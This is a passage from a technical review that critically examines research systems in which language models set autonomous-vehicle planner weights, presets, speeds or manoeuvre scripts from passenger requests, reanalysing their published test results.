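The researchers trained the model on traffic scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, paired with instructions and suitable controller values. Each image had an aggressive, a moderate and a conservative instruction. The model therefore learned what the annotators considered aggressive or gentle driving, which may not match what a particular passenger means. The 2024 paper gives the size of the training set as 10,000 pairs in one place and 1,200 in another, while the 2026 review gives 10,000 throughout.

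In the road tests, the car accelerated from a standstill to 50 km/h behind another vehicle, overtook that vehicle at 50 km/h, and turned left at 30 km/h. The researchers tried ten commands for each manoeuvre in five conditions (sun, rain, fog, snow and night). They compared their model with fixed controller settings and with GPT-4o, a larger model that received a few examples instead of special training. The overall driving score combines ten measurements of safety, comfort, response time and suitability.

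| Manoeuvre | Fixed settings | GPT-4o | On-board model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 75.6 | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Changing lane | 74.5 | 78.4 | 77.5 |
| Turning left | 70.4 | 71.4 | 74.4 |

These differences are small, and the researchers tuned the weight of each measurement separately for each manoeuvre, so the on-board model's lead of 0.1 over GPT-4o in acceleration could easily disappear under another weighting. GPT-4o also loses points for replying more slowly. Speed matters in a finished product but has little to do with whether the model interpreted the passenger's instruction correctly.

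The "command alignment" score seems more relevant, since it measures whether the six numbers fall within the ranges that experts considered right for the command. The on-board model scored 96.3 for accelerating, 92.2 for changing lane and 90.2 for turning left. The fixed settings, which ignore the passenger, scored 92.0, 88.5 and 88.0. Because ignoring the passenger already earns about 90 points out of 100, only about 10 points remain to show whether a model understands the command. For turning left, the on-board model gained only 2.2 of the 12 points available above the fixed settings.

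A similar problem affects the score for adapting to the weather. Fixed settings get 60 although they can't adapt. The on-board model scored 60.9 for accelerating, so it barely adapted to rain, fog, snow or darkness, while GPT-4o scored 71.3. Cui and colleagues suggest that their model treated accelerating on a clear, straight road as less dangerous. That is reasonable in sunshine, but accelerating hard on snow can make the car lose its grip even on an empty road.

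### Thirteen takeovers against three

The researchers then had seven people, aged 23 to 30, give at least five instructions for each manoeuvre. For each instruction, the participant took one trip with the on-board model and one with the ordinary controller at its default settings, without knowing which was which.

| Directness | Default settings | On-board model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (direct) | 19.44% | 5.56% | 71.4% |
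| Level 2 (moderately direct) | 12.12% | 6.06% | 50% |
| Level 3 (indirect) | 36.11% | 8.33% | 76.9% |

The paper's abstract reports the last reduction as "up to 76.9%". Seven people giving five instructions for each of three manoeuvres makes 105 pairs of trips, and the percentages fit groups of 36, 33 and 36 exactly. If those were the group sizes, the participants took over 7, 4 and 13 times with the default settings and 2, 2 and 3 times with the on-board model.

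The difference of 13 against 3 for indirect instructions is convincing, because a gap that large in the model's favour would arise at most about one time in a hundred if the two systems were equally good. The gap of 4 against 2 for moderately direct instructions would arise by chance between a quarter and a third of the time. Both calculations treat the trips as independent, which is a favourable assumption because the same seven people made all of them. The system also used a memory of each person's earlier feedback, so we can't attribute the whole difference to its understanding of the instructions.

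The default controller is an even weaker baseline than the keyword system, because its settings stayed the same whatever the participant said. Yet its takeover rates were mostly much lower than the keyword system's. This isn't evidence that ignoring people works better than listening for keywords, because the manoeuvres were different and the later study fixed the speeds in advance, which left participants less to object to. But because the baseline rates differ, the headline reductions, which Autoware lists side by side as 75.9% and 76.9%, are not a sound basis for ranking the two Purdue systems.

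In the later study, participants also rated the car after each trip, from 1 to 5, on reliability, trust, how well the driving matched their preferences, and how easy the system was to understand. The on-board model scored significantly higher than the default settings on several of these, including reliability and the match with preferences, and its advantage was clearest in lane changes and left turns. These ratings measure satisfaction more directly than takeovers do, but they rely on the same weak comparison.

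### Other cars and other instructions

In the 2026 review, Cui and colleagues also describe road tests of a different approach, in which a model chooses the driving action instead of adjusting a controller. They tested two small models on the same car. One picked a parking space from requests such as "Find a spot near the exit" and succeeded 95.18% of the time. The other followed short driving instructions such as "Turn left and stop near the crosswalk" over 28 to 38 metres and succeeded 85.91% of the time. The review reports 300 new instructions for each test, but neither percentage of 300 is a whole number.

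Success here meant that the car's action matched the instruction, which takeover rates can't show. By that stricter measure, about one in seven road instructions failed. It would be interesting to know how Talk2Drive would have done on the same test, at least for requests whose outcome can be checked, such as a lane change.

The same group has since tested the Lexus in snow. In *CAV Pilot Development and Deployment in Midwest Winter*, the final report of a project with US government funding, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2026) state that their system turned abstract requests into control adjustments on snow-covered surfaces and made the car safer. Winter is a useful test because the right settings depend on grip as well as on the passenger's wishes. A value of K_p that feels brisk on dry asphalt might spin the wheels on snow, and a passenger who says "I'm late" probably hasn't considered tyre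 friction. Snow can also hide lane markings and produce phantom obstacles in the laser scanner's data, making it harder for the car to detect its surroundings correctly.

*Autoware.Flex* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives passengers more influence than either of Purdue's controllers. Its language model changes a wide range of settings in a newer version of Autoware, including yes-or-no switches such as whether the car may use the opposite lane. The model first has to classify whether a sentence is about driving, a step that Talk2Drive's trigger word made unnecessary. Song and colleagues tested the system in a simulator and on a real vehicle, and report that it interpreted instructions effectively and carried them out safely.

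One of their examples is a traffic light stuck on red while a police officer waves cars through. The car would wait for green, so the passenger tells it to go. Unlike "drive gently", this instruction corrects the car's understanding of the road. If the passenger has misread the officer's signal, the car may enter the junction against a red light. Song and colleagues argue that responsibility for safety then lies with the person who gave the instruction.

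## In what form should the model hand its settings to the planner?

The language model in Talk2Drive writes raw controller values, while the one in LanguageMPC picks from short lists. Other groups have tried ratings out of ten, tested presets, speeds in metres per second, and short programs that switch between several planners. The choice of format determines which requests a passenger can make. It also affects how easily an engineer can trace an odd manoeuvre to the instruction that caused it, and how many settings need testing before the car goes on the road.

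### Ratings out of ten

The Delft planner's six adjustable weights differ so much in size that a language model would need information about the normal size of each one to propose them directly. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues avoid this by having GPT-4o-mini rate each term's importance in whole numbers, which ordinary software then converts to weights. Whole numbers also suit language models because these models process text in chunks called tokens, and decimals can be split awkwardly across them.

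The prompt includes a few rules of thumb, for example that strong acceleration calls for a higher weight on speed and a lower one on acceleration. The model answers in four steps: its interpretation of the request, ratings for all six terms (including those it leaves unchanged), the reference speed, and a description for the passenger that doesn't mention weights or costs. Because a language model writes from beginning to end, the interpretation can influence the ratings but not the other way round.

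The rescaling mentioned earlier follows this formula:

weight = expert value × rating / mean of the six ratings

The expert values are the engineers' hand-tuned settings. If the model gives every term the same rating, whether 3 or 8, the planner gets exactly those values. Here are the results for two requests, "I'm feeling dizzy" and "I am running super late, be super fast":

| Term | Expert value | Dizzy: rating | Dizzy: weight | Super fast: rating | Super fast: weight |
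|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.2 | 5 | 1.89 | 7 | 3.30 |
| Acceleration and braking | 0.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Steering rate | 0.1 | 7 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.09 |
| Steering angle | 2.0 | 6 | 2.06 | 4 | 1.71 |
| Deviation from path | 300 | 5 | 257 | 5 | 321 |
| Collision risk | 100 | 5 | 86 | 5 | 107 |

The mean rating is 5.83 for the first request and 4.67 for the second. The reference speeds are 10 and 15 m/s.

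In the last row, the collision weight changed even though the model rated collision risk at 5 both times. It fell to 100 × 5/5.83 = 86 for the dizzy passenger and rose to 100 × 5/4.67 = 107 for the one in a hurry. The software divides every weight by the mean rating, and the model's higher comfort ratings for the dizzy passenger raised that mean. To keep the dizzy passenger's collision weight at 100, the model would have had to raise its collision rating to 6, although the request had nothing to do with collisions.

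The division leaves the ratios between the six weights unchanged, so it would have no effect in the toy planner. It matters in MPPI because MPPI responds to absolute differences in cost. Suppose the temperature is 1 and two candidate sequences differ only in their risk of collision, which is 1% for one and 3% for the other. With a collision weight of 100, the safer sequence counts 7.4 times as much as the other in the average. With the dizzy passenger's weight of 86 it counts 5.6 times as much, and with the hurried passenger's weight of 107 it counts 8.5 times as much. The fixed penalty on risks above 5% is the same in all three cases. Engineers could remove the side effect by converting the collision rating separately, so that requests for comfort couldn't change the collision weight.

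This doesn't make the hurried passenger's car more cautious, because the reference speed lies outside the formula. Suppose the speed penalty is squared, as in the toy planner, and the car is doing 5 m/s. Going 1 m/s faster then reduces the speed penalty by 17 with the dizzy passenger's settings and by 63 with the hurried passenger's. The incentive to speed up is therefore nearly four times as strong with the hurried passenger's settings, while the collision weight is only a quarter higher.

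In the other requests, the ratings follow the strength of the words only loosely. "I am running late" produced the same numbers as "I am running super late, be super fast", except that collision risk got a 6 instead of a 5. The highest reference speed, 20 m/s, came from the milder "We are very late, please be quick". That request followed "I am running late" in the same conversation, so the model probably took it as a request for more than it had just given. The same sentence can therefore lead to different settings depending on what the passenger said earlier, so an engineer needs the whole conversation to reproduce a result.

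When the dizzy passenger said "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally," the model rated speed at 7 and everything else at 5. This put the speed weight 31% above the expert value and the others 6% below. The system already defined normal driving exactly, as six equal ratings, but the model did not use that setting. A "reset" command in ordinary software would have been more reliable for this request.

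Ratings do limit how far a weight can move. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model can raise any weight to at most four times its expert value (by rating that term 10 and the rest 1) and lower it to no less than about an eighth of that value. The paper defines the scale as 1 to 10, but the prompt specifies whole numbers from 0 to 10. A rating of 0 would remove a term, including the adjustable collision term, so the discrepancy is worth fixing.

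The passenger's choices are also limited to the terms in the cost function. One weight covers both acceleration and braking, so a passenger who enjoys brisk starts but hates hard stops can't have both. There is no setting for headway either, so a passenger who wants a longer gap would have to get it indirectly, through a higher collision weight or a lower reference speed.

### Presets that engineers have already driven

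A preset avoids the arithmetic because the model only has to name a driving style. LanguageMPC's weight sets are presets that Sha and colleagues chose themselves. In *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead built their presets from measurements of a simulated car's behavior.

They varied 12 planning settings in Apollo, an open-source driving package. Eight are cost weights, four for speed and four for the sideways path. The other four are limits: the strongest acceleration, the strongest braking, how steeply the path may cut across the lane, and a margin that determines how much room the path may use. They first tested how far each setting could move before something went wrong, such as a failed lane change or a car that left the road. Within those ranges they ran 465 simulated lane changes,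 of which 425 were valid. In each, the car approached traffic moving at 80 km/h from behind at 126 km/h.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the 425 runs into three groups by how the car had moved. The researchers labelled the groups aggressive (97 runs), normal (175) and conservative (153). From each group they picked three sets of settings to represent low, medium and high intensity, which made nine presets.

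Lane-change time and sideways acceleration made up 57% of the weighting in the clustering, while acceleration and braking made up only 7%. "Conservative" in this system therefore means mainly that the car changes lanes slowly. That may suit a carsick passenger on a motorway with many lane changes, but the label is a poor guide to how the car will brake in a queue.

Bi and colleagues then drove the nine presets in simulation on a model of an Austrian motorway with random traffic:

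| Preset | Average lane-change time (s) | Highest sideways acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive 1 | 2.48 | 3.54 |
| Aggressive 2 | 3.38 | 3.39 |
| Aggressive 3 | 3.72 | 3.37 |
| Normal 1 | 3.77 | 3.10 |
| Normal 2 | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Normal 3 | 4.45 | 2.99 |
| Conservative 1 | 5.17 | 2.85 |
| Conservative 2 | 5.55 | 2.64 |
| Conservative 3 | 6.17 | 2.04 |

The styles are in the right order on both measures, and the gentlest preset takes two and a half times as long to change lane as the briskest. But neighbouring styles can be very close. Aggressive 3 and normal 1 differ by only 0.05 seconds, much less than aggressive 1 and aggressive 2 do.

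The intensity levels are less successful. Level 3 was meant to be the strongest version of each style, but aggressive 3 is the mildest of the aggressive presets. The ranking may not have carried over from the single test scenario to the motorway, or the labels may have been reversed. The score used for the ranking was also a strange choice for the normal presets, since it measures how far a run is from average behaviour, and it's hard to see what a more intense version of normal driving would be. If the software responded to "a bit more aggressive, please" by moving from level 1 to level 3, the lane changes would become gentler. But anyone can find this mistake by reading the nine rows of presets, and correct it by renaming them.

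Presets can also include limits, which the Delft model cannot change. This is useful, but the limits need to be chosen carefully. The conservative presets allow planned braking of up to 2.5 m/s², compared with 3.0 for the aggressive ones, because lower limits make the ride smoother. At the speeds in the test scenario, a car closing on slower traffic uses 33 metres of the gap to match the traffic's speed under the conservative presets, and 27 under the aggressive ones. The starting gap of 70 metres was enough for both. With a shorter gap, the lower limit could be a problem, because a passenger who asked for caution would have a planner that can't brake as hard as the one for a passenger who asked for speed.

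### How often the model picked the right preset

Passengers often don't name a style, which makes it harder for a model to choose among the three. Bi and colleagues tested seven language models, most of them small enough that they might run in a car, on sets of 80 commands. On average, the models chose correctly 93.6% of the time when the commands stated the style, but only 71.8% of the time when the commands implied it, for instance by mentioning urgency or discomfort.

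Retrieval raised these figures to 97.0% and 82.0%. In retrieval, the software finds the three stored, labelled examples closest in meaning to the passenger's sentence and adds them to the prompt. A model that isn't sure what "my grandmother is in the back" implies about driving can then copy the answer to a similar sentence. With retrieval, the best model reached 87.5% on implied requests and the worst 77.5%.

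The examples in the collection came from language models too. Eight models wrote the commands, GPT-4.1 labelled them, another model checked the labels, and a person reviewed disagreements. Retrieval therefore brings the small models' interpretations of a sentence closer to those of larger models. Those interpretations are probably close to what most passengers mean, but Bi and colleagues have left tests with drivers for later.

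At 82% accuracy, the model picks the wrong style for about one implied request in six. In a preset system, such a mistake changes many settings at once. If the model confuses normal with conservative, the passenger may only notice that lane changes take a second or two longer or shorter. Confusing aggressive with conservative would be much worse, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. In the Delft system, by contrast, the model can get one rating slightly wrong and the rest right.

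### Speeds in metres per second

An engineer, or even a passenger, can judge a speed or headway without knowing how the planner works, because a two-second headway is the same time gap in any car. A rating or style name has meaning only within the software that converts it.

The Information and Decision Science Laboratory at Cornell University developed a virtual-reality driving simulator in which a language model adapts the car to the passenger's preferences. In the control problem Banerjie describes on the project's website, the car drives along a straight kilometre of road, through a 90-degree bend with a 150-metre radius, and along another straight kilometre. The planner controls only speed, since the car's path is fixed. GPT-4 reads the passenger's sentence and chooses five numbers. Two are desired speeds, one for the straights and one for the bend. The other three are weights on holding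 the desired speed, avoiding jerk, and comfort in the turn.

Banerjie's *trajectory results* give GPT-4's answers to three requests:

| Request | Straight (m/s) | Bend (m/s) | Speed weight | Jerk weight | Turning weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smooth ride without abrupt speed changes | 25 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| "Please drive fast." | 35 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| "I have motion sickness." | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

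School physics is enough to check the second row. Sideways acceleration in a bend is the speed squared divided by the radius, so in the same bend 15 m/s gives 1.5 m/s² and 30 m/s gives 6 m/s². The higher figure is about 0.6 times the force of gravity, and 70% more than the highest value in Apollo's most aggressive lane changes. GPT-4 nevertheless wrote that its values ensure "turns are handled safely". The planner might not reach 30 m/s, because the turning-comfort term favours a lower speed, but the target is much too fast for an ordinary passenger car trip. A line of code that calculates v²/r and rejects anything above, say, 3 m/s² would catch this error, but there is no equally simple check for a rating of 7.

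Taking the bend fast also saves little time. If we ignore the time spent speeding up and slowing down, the fast settings save 23 seconds on the two straights compared with the smooth ones, but only 8 seconds in the bend. A passenger in a hurry could have 35 m/s on the straights and 15 m/s in the bend, which keeps three quarters of the time saved with a quarter of the sideways force in the bend. Setting the two speeds separately makes this compromise possible. The Delft system has a single reference speed, so the model would have to rely on the steering weights to slow the car down in bends, and they might not slow it enough.

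GPT-4's answer to the motion-sick passenger begins by describing "the human's preference to drive slow", which the passenger had not mentioned. The settings are still sensible, with the same speeds as for the smooth ride and more weight on comfort in the turn, and slower driving may well help with motion sickness. But the restatement turned a symptom into a request for low speed, and on a long straight motorway a lower speed would not make the ride smoother, because a steady 35 m/s is no rougher than a steady 25 m/s. This is easy to spot when both the restatement and the speeds are in writing.

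The three weights in each answer add up to 1, so, as with the Delft ratings, more weight on one aim leaves less for the others. This doesn't reduce safety here because there is no other traffic and no collision term. Each aim is also scaled to a comparable size beforehand, so weights of 0.45 and 0.30 roughly reflect how much the two aims count relative to each other.

The design sends the first model's answers to a second language model, along with a template that describes the cost function as program code, and the second model fills in the template for the MPC program. This step makes the numbers harder to trace and can introduce errors, such as swapping the two speeds. The first model's answer already has named fields in a fixed order, so ordinary code could copy the five numbers across without that risk.

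### Scripts that switch between planners

None of these forms can handle "Could you pull over, please?" To pull over, the car has to slow down, wait for a gap, change lanes, and stop, and each stage has a different goal. But a single set of weights describes only one goal, or one compromise between several.

In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) give the model five MPC planners to choose from instead of one to adjust. There is one each for keeping the lane, changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right, accelerating and decelerating. The model works out a sequence of these behaviours from the passenger's words and a description of the traffic. In one example, it responds to "I feel unsafe" with a sequence of changing lane to the left, accelerating, and then keeping the lane.

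The model then writes a short script that runs the planners in this order. Each stage ends with a trigger, a condition that the software checks continuously against the car's sensor data. For example, the car might switch from decelerating to changing lane once the gap in the next lane exceeds 20 metres. The active planner computes a trajectory, and a conventional controller turns it into steering and pedal commands. The triggers adapt the script's timing to the traffic without another call to the model. LanguageMPC, by comparison, calls its model repeatedly during the drive.

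To test this, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,050 pairs of instructions and traffic scenes for nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded urban driving. They collected some real instructions and had commercial language models generate more, asking for conversational sentences that don't state the intention outright. About 70% of the instructions require a sideways manoeuvre such as a lane change, overtaking or pulling over. This makes the test harder than most of those described so far, in which the car only had to change its driving style.

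All the language-model systems in the comparison used DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024. "Completed" is the share of instructions that the car carried out, and "collision-free" is the share of scenes without a crash.

| Method | Completed | Collision-free |
|---|---|---|
| Script that schedules planners | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| DiLu++ (model chooses a planner repeatedly) | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Diffusion-ES (model changes the objective) | 0.28 | 0.82 |
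| PDM-Closed (no passenger instructions) | – | 0.97 |
| Replay of recorded human drives | – | 0.86 |

DiLu++ is the most informative comparison because it also chooses between motion planners, but queries the model repeatedly during the drive. It sometimes changed lane twice because it failed to track what it had already done. Writing the whole plan at the start evidently helps the model stay consistent. Diffusion-ES is closer to the Delft idea because its model modifies what the planner optimises. It performed worst, but it also generates trajectories in a completely different way and sometimes barely moved, so its result is not good evidence against changing weights.

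The replayed human drives crashed in 14% of scenes, although the original drivers presumably did not crash. Some of those collisions must come from simulated traffic that moves differently from the recorded traffic. The collision figures are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often a real car would crash.

The 84% completion rate may or may not include failures caused by misread instructions. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 identified the passenger's intention in 86% of cases, or 78% without the description of the traffic. For the comparison in the table, Liu and colleagues gave every language-model system the same behaviour sequences for each instruction. If those sequences include the model's misreadings, 84% is the success rate from sentence to finished manoeuvre, and almost every correctly understood instruction led to a completed manoeuvre. If the sequences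 were already correct, misreadings would bring the overall rate closer to 0.86 × 0.84, or 72%.

### Can the planners keep a bad script safe?

Liu and colleagues attribute the low collision rate to the model only deciding when to switch planners, while "every executed action comes from safety-constrained atomic planners". Their tests of the individual planners cast doubt on this explanation. Used alone, the lane-keeping, lane-changing and deceleration planners avoided collisions in 95% to 99% of scenes, but the acceleration planner did so in only 57%.

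That planner is evidently safe only when the script starts it at the right moment and ends it in time. If the model wrote a trigger that never fired, the car could stay in the acceleration stage. The design includes a fast inner loop for emergencies, which either failed to prevent the crashes or was switched off for these tests. The 99% for the full system therefore depends on the model writing good scripts as well as on the planners.

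Errors in triggers can be hard to notice. A gap of 20 metres is two seconds at 36 km/h but only one second at 72 km/h. If the model writes its script in slow traffic and the traffic then speeds up, a 20-metre trigger permits a much tighter lane change. A time gap would be better here, for the same reason that engineers state headway in seconds. The driving program described earlier that set off towards a stationary vehicle had a similar flaw in its distance threshold.

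Scripts are nevertheless the easiest of the four forms to investigate. If a car changed lane too early, an engineer can check in the log which trigger fired and at what gap, then read the line that caused it. With weights there is usually no such line, because the planner changes lane when the total cost of doing so falls below that of waiting, and six weights, the reference speed and the predicted traffic all contribute to both totals.

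Scripts are poorly suited to changing driving style. In this design the model schedules the planners but doesn't adjust them, so there is no obvious way to script a carsick passenger's request for "a bit gentler in the bends". The car could slow down before each bend, but the steering would stay the same.

### How many settings are there to test?

| Form | Possible outputs | Suits requests like | Cannot express |
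|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (Delft) | About 984,000 sets of weights for each reference speed | "Smoother steering, but same speed" | A sequence of manoeuvres |
| Presets (Apollo) | 9 | "Drive conservatively" | A mixture of styles |
| Physical quantities (Cornell) | About 8,000 in round numbers | "Fast, but slowly round the bend" | Anything without its own number |
| Scripts (Liu and colleagues) | 125 three-stage sequences, each with any number of triggers | "Pull over" | A change of style within a manoeuvre |

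The first figure counts the combinations of six ratings from 1 to 10, excluding any that is a multiple of another, since both give the same weights. The Cornell figure assumes that GPT-4 uses only steps of 5 m/s and 0.05, as in the three published answers, and never sets a weight to zero.

If each set of weights needed only one minute of real-time simulation, testing every Delft combination in a single traffic scene would take almost two years. Testing the nine presets would take nine minutes, leaving time for thousands of other scenes. Engineers with many computers can shorten the two years considerably, and a well-chosen sample would cover much of the range because the car will drive almost identically under most neighbouring combinations. Sampling is less reassuring for scripts because a small change in a trigger can determine whether the car changes lanes.

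A developer could combine two of the forms by providing each of the five planners in aggressive, normal and conservative versions. A script could then express "pull over gently", and engineers would have 15 planners to test individually. Liu and colleagues suggest extending the system by adding verified planners.

The model would then have to get both the manoeuvre and the style right. In the published tests, DeepSeek-V3 identified 86% of intentions, and the smaller models, with retrieval, identified 82% of implied styles. The tests used different models and sentences, but if those rates held and the errors were independent, the model would get both right about 71% of the time.

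## Do new settings give the passenger the ride they asked for?

A car can receive sensible settings and still not give the passenger the ride they asked for. Even if the model correctly raises the weight on smoothness for a carsick passenger, someone has to measure the ride to find out whether it became smoother.

### Eight requests in the same merge

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested this on the Delft planner with eight passenger requests. In each simulated run, the car merged into a lane of slow traffic in a scene from nuPlan. The other vehicles followed the same speed profile in every run, so only the car's settings changed.

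| Request | Reference speed (m/s) | Average speed (m/s) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Time to merge (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy" | 10 | 3.33 | 0.25 | 10.2 |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally" | 10 | 3.50 | 0.22 | 10.0 |
| "I am running super late, be super fast" | 15 | 3.53 | 0.27 | 10.0 |
| "Keep it safe though, there is a lot of traffic" | 15 | 3.48 | 0.24 | 10.1 |
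| "Be conservative" | 10 | 3.14 | 0.28 | 10.4 |
| "But don't be too slow" | 10 | 3.26 | 0.22 | 10.3 |
| "I am running late" | 15 | 3.53 | 0.24 | 10.0 |
| "We are very late, please be quick" | 20 | 3.52 | 0.28 | 10.0 |

The reference speed ranged from 10 to 20 m/s, but the average speed hardly changed because it depended on the traffic. Over about 15 seconds, the "super fast" car travelled only half a metre further than the one told to drive normally.

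The dizzy passenger's ride was slightly rougher than the normal one. The average acceleration, including braking, was 0.25 m/s² instead of 0.22, and the average steering rate was 0.67 radians per second instead of 0.62. Yet the dizzy passenger's settings favored a smoother ride, since their ratings gave acceleration about twice as much importance relative to speed as the normal ratings did.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues write that comfort requests lowered acceleration and steering rates. This is true of the dizzy passenger's ride compared with that of the "very late" passenger, whose car had a steering rate of 0.85, but not compared with normal driving, which is the comparison a dizzy passenger would care about. "Be conservative" also produced as much acceleration as the most urgent request.

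The paper also treats a shorter distance travelled as a sign of a smoother manoeuvre. But dividing each distance by the average speed gives about 14.8 seconds for every run, so the distance only reflects the average speed. By this measure, "Be conservative" gave the smoothest ride, despite its high acceleration.

### Why the ride didn't follow the weights

In traffic, asking for more speed can make the ride rougher. When the passenger went from "I am running late" to "We are very late", the model raised both the reference speed and the speed weight. If the speed penalty is squared, as in the toy planner, this roughly doubled the planner's incentive to speed up. Traffic blocked the car, so it merged no sooner, but its steering rate rose by 21% and its acceleration by 17%. The lower comfort weights probably contributed to these increases, since they penalized small adjustments less.

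Slow driving doesn't guarantee smooth driving either. The total amount by which the car sped up and slowed down, calculated as average acceleration multiplied by the run's duration, was 4.1 m/s for "Be conservative" and 3.3 m/s for normal driving. The cautious car may have dropped back from a gap and then had to catch up, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

The weights also affect each other's results. During a merge, the reference path leads into the new lane, so a higher path weight pulls the car across more strongly. The prompt, however, describes the path weight as making the car resist leaving the centre of its lane. A model that raises it to steady the ride for a nervous passenger may get sharper steering, even if it also raises the penalty on steering rate.

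Some of the differences may be due to chance, because MPPI's random sampling can make two runs with the same settings differ. The paper gives one figure per measurement for each request and doesn't report the spread or the number of repeats.

Some later runs, in which the passenger corrected the model's proposal before the car used it, give a rough idea of how much the measurements differ between rides with similar settings. The paper numbers these runs inconsistently, so this comparison assumes that they are listed in the same order as their settings. One run differed from "But don't be too slow" by one point in two ratings, and its average acceleration was 0.25 instead of 0.22. Another differed from "We are very late" by one point in three ratings, and its steering rate was 0.90 instead of 0.85. These gaps are as large as the ones between the dizzy and normal rides. The test is therefore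 only weak evidence that comfort settings make the ride worse, and it doesn't show that they make it better.

### Nearly the same settings, and a crash

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also tested the planner on a ramp where the car has to yield to a driver who won't make room, then merge and accelerate. The model received a description of the situation instead of a passenger's request. One description said that the car had already joined the lane, the road ahead was clear, and there was no immediate risk of collision. In fact the car still had to merge, so with the settings the model chose for this description, it hit the other vehicle.

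The paper's explanation is that these settings didn't prioritise collision risk. However, the model's ratings give a collision weight of 100, the same as the engineers' own value. They differ from the ratings for "you can drive normally" only in the rating for acceleration and braking, which is 3 instead of 5, and the reference speed is the same. The "normal" settings have a slightly lower collision weight, 94.

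An engineer looking only at the two sets of numbers would have had little reason to expect a crash from one and an uneventful merge from the other. The outcomes probably differed mainly because of the scene, since the drivers in the earlier test cooperated. The paper doesn't report how the car would have driven on the ramp with the "normal" settings, which would have been a useful comparison.

Bi and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing their Apollo presets based on the lane changes they produced, but each preset had only one motorway drive.

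### A race car that checks its own driving

In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a language model does two separate jobs, changing the settings and checking the driving. They built it at ETH Zurich and Zhejiang University for a one-tenth-scale race car that follows a racing line around a closed track using model predictive control (MPC).

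The first module, DecisionxLLM, checks whether the car is obeying an instruction. It receives four or five samples of the car's state from the past two seconds, including its speed, its sideways position, and its distance from the walls. In one example, the instruction is "Drive normally!", but the car is weaving at 1 m/s, 10 centimetres from the right-hand wall. The model classifies this as not normal and outputs a plain-language instruction to speed up, weave less and keep farther from the wall.

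MPCxLLM, the second module, turns the correction into new planner settings. Its prompt contains the cost function and a list of 11 adjustable numbers, with a range and a default for each. Five are cost weights. The others are limits on speed, acceleration and sideways acceleration, plus a safety margin at the edge of the track. The model can therefore slow the car by lowering its maximum speed, which has a much more predictable effect than changing a weight.

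### How well did the model judge the driving?

To test DecisionxLLM, Baumann and colleagues paired each of 200 short driving records with eight instructions, such as "Reverse the car!" and "Drive faster than 3 m/s!". For each of the 1,600 pairs, the model had to determine whether the car was following the instruction. The correct answers came from simple rules, such as requiring a negative speed for reversing.

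| Model | Accuracy alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 92.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 77.8% | 82.5% | 87.3% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 72.2% | 78.7% | 82.6% |

Retrieval here adds hints that engineers wrote about this car, such as that less than 0.4 metres from a wall counts as close. GPT-4o gained most from them, perhaps because it was better at applying a threshold once given one. The researchers fine-tuned the two smaller models on 626 examples that GPT-4o had written.

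These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how often the correct answer was "no". If each record matched only one of the eight instructions, a program that always answered "no" would be right 87.5% of the time, slightly more often than the fine-tuned Qwen model. Some records must match several instructions, since a car on the racing line is also driving forwards, so that program's real accuracy would be lower, but Baumann and colleagues don't report it.

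Rules supplied the correct answers for this test, so those same rules would score 100% on it. A language model is only worth using for instructions that have no such rule, like "drive the way my father used to", but the test can't include those because nobody could compute the right answer. Even on the simple instructions, GPT-4o with retrieval got only 84% of the reversing cases right, although the sign of one number determines the right answer.

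### Did the new settings change the driving?

Baumann and colleagues tested MPCxLLM in simulation with four instructions and compared the errors with those under the default settings. The instructions were to stay as far from the walls as possible, follow a speed of 1.25 m/s, reverse at 1 m/s, and "Reduce jerkyness!" The errors are root mean squares, which give large deviations extra weight. For the last instruction, the error is the car's acceleration.

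| Settings from | Distance from centreline (m) | Error at 1.25 m/s (m/s) | Error in reverse (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.7 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.5% |
| With retrieval | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 43.2% |
| With retrieval and fine-tuning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 52.2% |
| The same, compressed for the car's computer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 46.8% |
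| GPT-4o with retrieval | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 46.3% |

About seven tenths of the paper's headline figure of 52.2% comes from the two instructions that name a speed. The default settings make the car drive forwards, so when the instruction is to reverse, almost any settings that make it do so will look like a big improvement. Ordinary code could also copy a speed from an instruction into the speed limits.

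Of the four requests, the one for a smoother ride is closest to what a carsick passenger would say, but its results are much weaker. The fine-tuned Qwen model reduced acceleration by 23%, but the compressed version, which is meant for the car, raised it 3% above the default.

Without retrieval, both small models made the ride rougher when told to make it smoother. Phi-3-mini raised the acceleration from 1.5 to 11.8 m/s², which is more than the acceleration of gravity. The default settings limit speeding up and braking to 5 m/s², so the model may have loosened the limits it should have tightened, or the car may have hit something. With retrieval, the same model lowered the acceleration to 0.3 m/s². One of the retrieved hints was that a smooth ride needs a low limit on sideways acceleration and limits close to zero on speeding up and braking, so the model mostly had to follow instructions that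 an engineer had already written.

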